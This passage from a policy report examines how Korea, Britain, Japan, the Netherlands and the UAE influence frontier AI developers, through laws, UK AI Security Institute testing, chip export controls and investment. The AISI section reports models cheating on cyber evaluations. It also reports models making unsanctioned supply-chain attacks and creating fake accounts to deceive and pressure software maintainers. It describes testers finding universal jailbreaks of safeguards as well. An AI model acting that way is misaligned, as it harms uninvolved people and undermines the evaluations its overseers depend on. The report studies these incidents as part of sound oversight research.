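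Korea's firm duty on frontier developers, in Article 32, is to assess the risks of their most powerful models. The researchers count risk assessment separately from evaluation. For now, Korea doesn't clearly require developers to test these models, and a careful written analysis might satisfy Article 32. In practice, it is difficult to judge whether a model helps hackers without trying it, and the ministry's notices could make such tests compulsory.

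### What foreign developers have done in Korea

The best evidence of compliance concerns a much simpler duty, which requires foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in Korea and report the appointment to the ministry. It applies to companies with at least 1 trillion won in annual sales, 10 billion won in sales of AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. By August 2026, more than six months after the law took effect, only Anthropic had done both, according to 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Google had applied and was supplying missing information, while OpenAI had not completed the process.

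The ministry responded by planning to meet the companies before the end of the year. People in the industry said that developers saw little urgency because they were already in regular contact with officials, and that some might be waiting for lawmakers to change the rule. The fine gives them no reason to hurry either, since a Korean law firm might well charge more than $21,000 a year to act as representative.

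Anthropic's appointment of a representative is level 3 influence, and the cause is unusually clear, because a company would be unlikely to register one with a Korean ministry unless Korean law required it. But the appointment doesn't show how Anthropic trains or tests its models.

An older law may give Korea's Fair Trade Commission a contact at OpenAI before the ministry in charge of AI has one. In November, the commission told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI and Google, to name representatives by January 21 under a consumer protection law for online commerce. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that companies may face immediate investigation if they don't comply, though there is a three-month grace period.

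Korean companies seem to care most about other parts of the Act. By September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The ministry also has other priorities. It plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety next year and more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

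The law could still become stricter. Members of parliament introduced nine amendments in about six weeks from late June (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current Act has no adequate system for this, though officials had presented the Act as a world first in frontier safety.

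### Why British and Australian rules miss developers

Britain has 44 provisions and Australia 45, each almost three times as many as Korea's 16. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. If someone uses a model to make illegal images and posts them online, these laws can punish the offender and require the platform to act, but they don't require the developer to check beforehand whether its model will produce such images.

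This happens because governments have mostly extended laws they already had. A regulator that already supervises platforms can easily add a rule on AI-generated content, since it knows the companies and has powers over them. It has no such relationship with an AI developer in San Francisco. About four in five of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified existed before they took on AI work. Britain has also given much of the work to its own public authorities, with ten provisions directing them to assess AI risks.

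Australia's binding rules are also limited to particular sectors. One, for example, covers companies that supply certain internet services. More than half of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions come from one state, New South Wales. Its assessment framework requires state agencies to answer questions about the AI they use, including some that worry safety researchers most, such as whether a system resists being shut down or deceives people. The answers would affect a developer only if they led an agency to stop buying its product.

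### Why companies may obey Japan's guidance

None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding, but its June 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI reads like a set of orders. Suppliers have to complete check sheets on testing, and systems are checked before they go into use and again after a major update to the model. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert said that when the government wanted to keep a telecoms supplier out on security grounds, it issued guidance that didn't name the company, but everyone knew which one it meant.

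A bank in the UAE risks losing its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance on AI. In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves.

In all three countries, though, the guidance works on companies that depend on the local authorities. A Japanese telecoms operator needs its ministry's goodwill for decades, while Anthropic needs it mainly to win Japanese government contracts. The prospect of those contracts could be enough to get a developer to share test results, especially if it has already run the tests for other customers, but probably not to make it delay a new model. Schwab and colleagues report no case in which a frontier developer changed a model because of Japanese guidance.

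### What a count of laws can show about influence

The mapping is a draft working paper with some flaws. Its main results table lists Taiwan as having rules on evaluation, for instance, while the text says it has none. The researchers used AI models to help extract about 80% of the records and checked each one against the original document. They have not published the individual provisions, so outsiders can't easily recheck the 22% figure. The four areas also come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. These problems are unlikely to overturn the main finding, because the gap between the EU and everyone else is so wide.

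A bigger limitation is that the researchers studied texts. They interviewed experts on only three countries, Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied on written comments for the other seventeen jurisdictions. They learned from an interview, not from the documents, that Japanese companies treat guidance as an order, so they could have missed the same habit in other countries.

The results also don't settle the argument with Leicht, who thinks middle powers should stop trying to steer development. Schwab and colleagues observe that most of these governments already do what he recommends, because their rules govern how people use AI. But a list of laws can't show whether these governments concluded that they couldn't regulate developers or never tried to.

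Of the four levels of influence, the mapping can establish level 2 at most. The EU and Korea have put duties on frontier developers into law, but only other evidence, such as OpenAI's incident report to the EU or Anthropic's Korean representative, can show that a developer responded. Most of the other provisions don't reach even level 2, because they aren't addressed to developers. A country can also have influence that doesn't show up in its laws. No British law requires developers to submit their models for testing, yet Britain got access to Mythos months before the EU did.

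## The UK AI Security Institute

Successive British governments have chosen to fund a team of testers rather than pass a law, and the team is good enough that frontier developers want to work with it. Rishi Sunak, who created the team as prime minister, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

### From safety to security

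The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that spring with £100 million. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). They wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and freedom of speech. The new name probably also made it easier to work with the Trump administration, which renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) four months later.

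AISI is part of the science ministry and has no regulatory powers. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's AI Office has a few dozen people to check models. AISI's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI also has priority on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, more than Mistral used to train Large 4. That is plenty for testing, because running a model takes far less computing than training one.

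### How a pre-release test works

A test starts with a voluntary agreement between AISI and the developer, which decides what to supply and when. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 shows how much a willing company will hand over. The aim was to find out whether people could get round the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping to make biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received:

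- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A tester who is banned after a few attempts learns little. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a criminal could get from it if those safeguards failed. Anthropic gave testers the scores its classifiers assigned to each request, so they could see how close each attack came to working.

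Tests have no standard length. The work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, with meetings about once a week. Other tests have been more rushed. When AISI and its American counterpart published their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they warned that their time had been limited.

AISI's first published tests, in 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. AISI has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. Models can distort test results by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

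The developer receives detailed reports of the weaknesses, makes fixes and often sends AISI a new version to test again. The public sees much less, usually a short report from AISI or a few paragraphs in the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. The developer decides for itself whether to release the model, as AISI doesn't issue a pass or fail.

### What developers changed

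During the biological work, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and they set off many warnings while developing it.

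OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that one of AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer of protection, and that OpenAI was still repairing the weakness when it published the card. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack in public would have triggered enough warnings to get banned. This may well be true, but OpenAI released the model without waiting for the repair.

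Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that government testers tried several early versions of its classifiers and found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic then redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just block that attack.

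This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the developers themselves link specific findings to specific fixes. But both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, and they published their accounts on the same day. Anthropic doesn't separate the British findings from the American ones. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, so it might have found some of the weaknesses without AISI.

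The evidence still supports level 3 of the four levels of influence. AISI's work is more useful than another level 3 example, Anthropic's representative in Korea, because a better classifier protects people in every country where the developer uses it. It isn't level 4, because the companies wanted their safeguards to work and were glad to learn where they didn't. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of an AISI finding, and the GPT-5 card describes the opposite.

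Safeguards have improved across the industry, though unevenly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) finds that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months apart from it. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and it can't take credit for all of the improvement.

### An accident and two later tests

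In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests, though nobody suffered any real harm. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. Schwab and colleagues put the total at nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs.

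To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which was common practice. The models had therefore not escaped. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests. AISI asks developers to be careful but had been careless itself, although it did publish the incident. Anthropic did its own analysis of why the model behaved as it did.

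AISI then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, this time without real targets. Before the model's public release, testers asked it to complete a cyber evaluation in which other AI models simulated everything it encountered, including the software projects and their developers. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its tactics included creating fake identities to deceive developers. Constantin (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of simulations in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

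The 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI had again switched off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour and had built the scenarios to resemble those where models had already misbehaved.

On December 1, AISI published a test of AI models' hacking skill. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review. Testers did not plant a way in, so a model had to find its own (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

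| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The results for the two older models come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, its cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate above about 78% on this network, but they are weak evidence about other networks.

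The two kinds of test influence developers differently. A jailbreak is a fault that the developer can repair before sending the system back. A high score on Zero Energy gives a government reason to hurry to protect its power grid, but the developer may regard the score as progress.

### Whether goodwill softens the results

AISI can't force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only legislation could change this. Such weak powers are normal, as Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied can act on their findings.

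Testers who need a company's permission may avoid embarrassing it. AISI published little about named models in its early years. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations. AISI also reported results for 22 models without naming them, so a hospital choosing between those models could not have learned which was the weakest.

AISI has since become more open. In 2026 it published critical findings about named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It released the GPT-6 Astra report four days after the news that Britain might lose access to new American models, when an institute nervous about losing access would have had good reason to wait. This is some evidence against the worry, though outsiders can't see what AISI decides not to publish.

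The institute also tests open-weight models, which it can do without anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Such testing is independent of the developer, but it comes too late to change copies people have already downloaded.

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that it got results sooner than the law did. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers almost four months later. A law requiring everything OpenAI supplied in 2025 would also be hard to write, and a company might let its lawyers decide what to share with a regulator that could fine it.

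### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 it became clear that AISI also depended on the US government's goodwill. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Before the Politico report, Anthropic's exclusion of AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 had looked like one company's decision.

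An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

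The administration reversed its decision after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give Britain early access without damaging their relations with the White House. The reason for the reversal isn't public, so crediting British diplomacy would be a guess. Tests resumed quickly enough that little was lost this time. But a developer that releases a model during such a gap gets no British findings before the public starts using it, and an attacker may be the first to discover what AISI would have found.

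### The promised British law

A law could make this access more secure, and Labour has promised one since 2024. Its election manifesto that year said the party would introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and give AISI more independence from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

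By mid-November 2026 AISI still had no legal power to demand a model from a developer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but didn't rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On September 22 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute will help write them but isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. Formal technical standards might follow later, but this approach falls well short of the manifesto.

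Britain could probably enforce a modest testing law. Its economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so its proportional share of Anthropic's revenue would be a little under €1 billion a year. Supplying a model for testing costs far less than that, so Anthropic would lose more money by leaving the British market than by complying.

As with the EU's rules, however, a developer could comply by delaying the model's release in one market. If the White House objected to early testing, a delay would be the easiest way to satisfy both governments, but AISI would no longer test the model before its worldwide release. Voluntary access, while it lasts, lets AISI look for faults before anyone is exposed to them.

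### The international network

Other governments have copied the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, several of which had British help. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes a narrower job and omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

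That job is to agree on how to measure what AI systems can do. Two institutes can test the same model and get different results if one allows it more computing time. AISI has shown that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Without agreed methods, a developer could cite whichever government's result it preferred. The members compared methods before the India summit in February 2026 and again in Seoul in July.

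The network can't require anyone to hand over a model. Britain cooperates most closely with individual countries. In May 2026, for example, it agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings and work on testing methods. Britain also has influence through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. Supplying the tool gives a country some say in what testers measure, but does not by itself change what developers build.

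Smaller members contribute knowledge that the UK institute lacks. In early 2025 Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise that tested safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that they tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led on cybersecurity. Kenya can't afford a hundred specialists, but its testers can notice when a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili. Developers can fix such faults, and findings of this kind led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards in 2025.

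## Chip suppliers and Gulf investors

Britain's testers depend on companies and a foreign government that can deny them access. A country that supplies something developers can't do without ought to be in a stronger position. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply hardware that frontier developers need, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) offers money, electricity and land.

### Why nobody can quickly replace ASML

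Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so more computing power fits on each chip. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of about 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. To make EUV light, the machine fires a laser at about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

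Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought one to market. Chinese engineers had built a prototype by early 2025, but it had not produced a working chip by that December, according to the journalist Fanny Potkin.

Other countries are part of the same supply chain. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines and Trumpf makes the lasers. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and Japanese companies also make most of those chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan uses all of this equipment to manufacture Nvidia's chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory the chips need, though the American company Micron also makes it.

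TSMC, Nvidia and usually a cloud company stand between ASML and any frontier developer. If the Dutch government wanted Anthropic to test its models for longer, it could threaten to stop ASML from supplying TSMC, but a cutoff would also hurt Apple and every other TSMC customer. Anthropic's existing chips would keep working, so the company would probably not feel the shortage for a year or more.

### Dutch export controls from 2018 to 2026

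In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. The Trump administration wanted to stop the sale but had no legal means. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* explains that the US could control a foreign product only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value. An audit found the machine fell below that threshold.

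American officials therefore pressed the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. In July 2019 the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on June 30, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

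The US then asked for limits on the older DUV machines. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement with the US on chip technology, and in March the Dutch government announced that ASML would need licences for its most advanced DUV models. The requirement took effect that September. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* claims that the US brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. If so, the Dutch were weighing ASML's sales against European security.

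In October 2023 the US extended its own rules to some mid-range DUV machines going to certain advanced Chinese factories. Around the end of that year, the Dutch government partly revoked an export licence, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). By April 2024 the Biden administration wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that China already owned, Fortune (2024) reported. The Dutch did not impose a general ban on servicing.

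The Netherlands got fairly little in return. After Dutch companies complained that the controls of October 2022 didn't cover American etching equipment, the US restricted that too, according to IEP Bocconi. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for two mid-range DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that this moved the decision on these machines from Washington to The Hague rather than adding a new restriction. In December the US also exempted 33 countries from some new licence requirements for chipmaking equipment. The official list, BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, includes the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan.

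The Dutch had thus gained some control over their own licences, and ASML had kept most of its Chinese business. China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would undo much of this. It would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. Without maintenance, machines in Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

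In November, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, criticised the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China, telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30 (Xinhua (2026), *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). In early December, Congress was trying to fold the bill into the annual defence act and pass it before the holidays (葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). If it passes, the Dutch plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

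### Whose policy the chokepoint served

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a theory of such cases in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks such as finance and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A state can watch what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use it.

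On this account the Dutch government should have the power, since it has jurisdiction over ASML. But Farrell and Newman also discuss SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 on the EU's orders, after members of the US Congress had threatened it with sanctions. A powerful state can therefore use a hub in an allied country if the ally, or the company, depends on that state for other things. The Netherlands relies on the US for its defence, and ASML makes its EUV light source in San Diego.

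The Dutch controls mainly served American policy. The US asked first at almost every step, and the Dutch government usually agreed to part of the request. The Dutch may still have acted on their own judgement. Reinette Klever, then trade minister, cited "our safety" as the reason for the 2024 rules (The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024)), and the Netherlands has its own reasons not to help China make advanced weapons.

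Because of the controls, Chinese AI developers probably had fewer and worse chips, which must have slowed their work and raised their costs. But neither government asked them to test or secure their models differently, so the controls are not an example of influence over safety. They did affect who could build frontier models, but the US would deserve most of the credit or blame for that.

### What the UAE bought

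The UAE controls no chokepoint, but it has plenty of money, energy and land. It began by distancing itself from China. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

The United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, during President Trump's visit in May 2025. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. The first project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

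As conditions of the deal, the UAE promised to keep the chips out of China and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it got at home. The US also kept control of the export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, subject to security and reporting rules. That is about a third of G42's share for one year under the preliminary agreement. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power capacity.

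American companies started earlier. By late 2025 Microsoft was offering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on chips it had installed in the UAE, equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. It also had a licence for the equivalent of another 60,400.

Chatham House describes this as alignment from a position of strength, in which the UAE gave up its hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. The description is fair, but the US still decides what the UAE can have, even as a valued customer and host. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would have given no more protection against the June 2026 cut-off than one in Europe, and getting one chip licence doesn't guarantee getting the next.

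### Pax Silica

The US has tried to bring suppliers and investors into one group. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an alliance to coordinate supply chains for chips, AI, critical minerals and energy, and to reduce dependence on China. Taiwan took part in the launch as a guest. Members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore, Israel, India, Qatar and the UAE. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

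The Dutch had also attended the launch but waited to sign alongside the European Commission. Sjoerdsma signed during a trip to Washington on which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, explains that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that the existing controls were enough. Five months later Congress was still pursuing the bill, so membership had not yet achieved the main Dutch aim.

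Pax Silica's declaration is about secure supplies and sets no rules for AI models. Pax Silica includes most of the countries that could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or memory from American developers, and they joined to make supply more dependable.

### States between the two great powers

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about such countries. Tran calls them "technological swing states", meaning countries with real technical strengths that can work with both the United States and China. Tran argues that they can gain influence because nobody fully understands how advanced AI systems work. Governments can't tell whether a model is safe just by inspecting it, so they rely on audits, certificates and other procedures, which a mid-sized country can help design.

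South Korea's strategy is to delay choosing between the US and China, because a firm choice would be hard to reverse. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the US for its defence and for chipmaking tools. When the US tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American tools into their Chinese factories. Tran argues that the US had to be careful because too much pressure might push South Korea towards China.

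Singapore instead cooperates with different partners on different subjects. It designs its AI rules to fit international standards, so companies can use one set of procedures in several markets. India tries to change what governments talk about, for example by promoting "AI for All" when it chaired the G20 in 2023.

The Korean case is the most relevant to chip supply, and it shows how fragile the gains are. The Trump administration replaced the standing waivers with approvals for one year at a time. Tran says the study traces a fit between a country's position and its strategy but does not prove that one caused the other. The US had its own reason to grant the waivers, since cutting off Samsung and SK Hynix could have disrupted the world's memory supply. Korea obtained permission for its own companies to keep operating, and it did not use its position to ask anything of AI developers.

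### A joint threat to stop frontier development

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, think middle powers should ask for much more. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose an agreement to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans, which they fear nobody could control. Middle powers would begin the agreement without waiting for the United States or China. Members would give up such research, check each other's compliance, and use trade restrictions and stronger threats against countries that continued.

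Leicht praises the proposal for stating honestly what it would take to stop the great powers, but thinks it would be impossible to win support for it. He objects that it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". A member that quietly kept selling would benefit from the others' efforts, and the US would have a strong incentive to reward it.

Suppose Norvia makes a part for AI chips and has joined the agreement, and the halt works even without Norvia. The figures here are invented. A successful halt is worth €20 billion a year to Norvia in avoided risk. Holding back its exports costs it €12 billion in lost sales and American retaliation. If it keeps exporting while the others hold back, the US rewards it with €5 billion in orders.

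| Norvia's result (€ billion a year) | Other members hold firm | Other members sell |
|---|---|---|
| Norvia holds firm | 20 − 12 = 8 | −12 |
| Norvia sells | 20 + 5 = 25 | 0 |

Norvia does better by selling, whether or not the others sell. If every member has the same figures, they all sell and gain nothing, when each would have gained €8 billion if none had sold. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making the halt more valuable doesn't help, because Norvia gets that benefit whether or not it sells. The members could agree to penalize any member that sells, but the penalty would have to exceed €17 billion.

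A good reply is that some members can't free-ride, because the halt would fail without them. If Norvia and another member make the same essential part, developers can buy all they need from whichever one sells. If Norvia sold, the halt would fail and Norvia would get only the €5 billion reward for selling, less than the €8 billion it gets by holding firm with the others. The Netherlands and Japan were in a similar position in 2023. Both make DUV machines, so controls in only one country would have sent some Chinese buyers to the other, which helps explain why Washington negotiated with both.

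Norvia would still have to trust the others, because on these figures it should hold firm only if it is more than 80% sure that all of them will. If there are five other members and each independently has a 95% chance of holding firm, the chance that all five do is 77%. But if Norvia valued a successful halt at €125 billion, a 10% chance would be enough. A government that shared Conjecture and ControlAI's fear of human extinction would put the value far higher. The proposal therefore depends mostly on whether several governments come to believe in the danger at about the same time. The governments that joined Pax Silica in 2026 evidently weren't planning on the basis of that belief.

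The Netherlands is a special case because it could block the supply of new EUV machines by itself, and no other country could replace them. It wouldn't need to trust other countries to cooperate, but it would face the retaliation alone while every other country shared the benefit. Leicht accepts that chip suppliers have leverage over AI development, but he calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks a government might still use it if AI had already damaged its economy or security badly enough.

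### Access without a say over safety

No government in these cases used chips, capital or land to make a developer change how it tests, secures or releases its models. The Netherlands bargained over licences, South Korea over its factories in China, and the UAE over chips. Even Winter-Levy, who recommends that middle powers use chokepoints, mainly sees them as a way to keep access to the best models.

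A supplier country has good reason to put access first. A minister who wins cheaper chips or more export licences can point to jobs at home. Leicht warns that pushing for longer safety tests in California would use up scarce bargaining power on something that benefits everyone else too.

Gulf investors deal with developers directly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But developers can take the money without giving up control. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf. He also admitted that a company hoping to raise more money later might find it harder to resist an investor's wishes. Such influence would be hard for outsiders to see, and it might serve a Gulf government's political interests rather than safety.

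The host of a data centre could make a more precise demand than a chip supplier. The UAE could, for example, write into a lease that OpenAI must report serious incidents at the site and let outside experts inspect its security. This would cost OpenAI little compared with a new campus. But a host that asks for more than its rivals may lose the project, and the UAE competes with neighbouring Saudi Arabia. When the US approved 35,000 chips for the Emirati company G42, it approved the same number for the Saudi company Humain.

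## Summits, declarations and voluntary commitments

Countries that use their bargaining power to get chips and access can still ask developers for safety promises. Governments have done so since 2023 at a series of AI summits and at the United Nations, mostly without threatening companies that refused. Even so, one promise began as a company's own policy, became a summit pledge and ended up in law. Under it, developers publish a framework stating which dangers would make them hold back a model.

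### Safety frameworks before Seoul

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, drawing on ideas from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. These frameworks list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a developer must have ready before it releases a model with those abilities. One example is the ability to give people with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.

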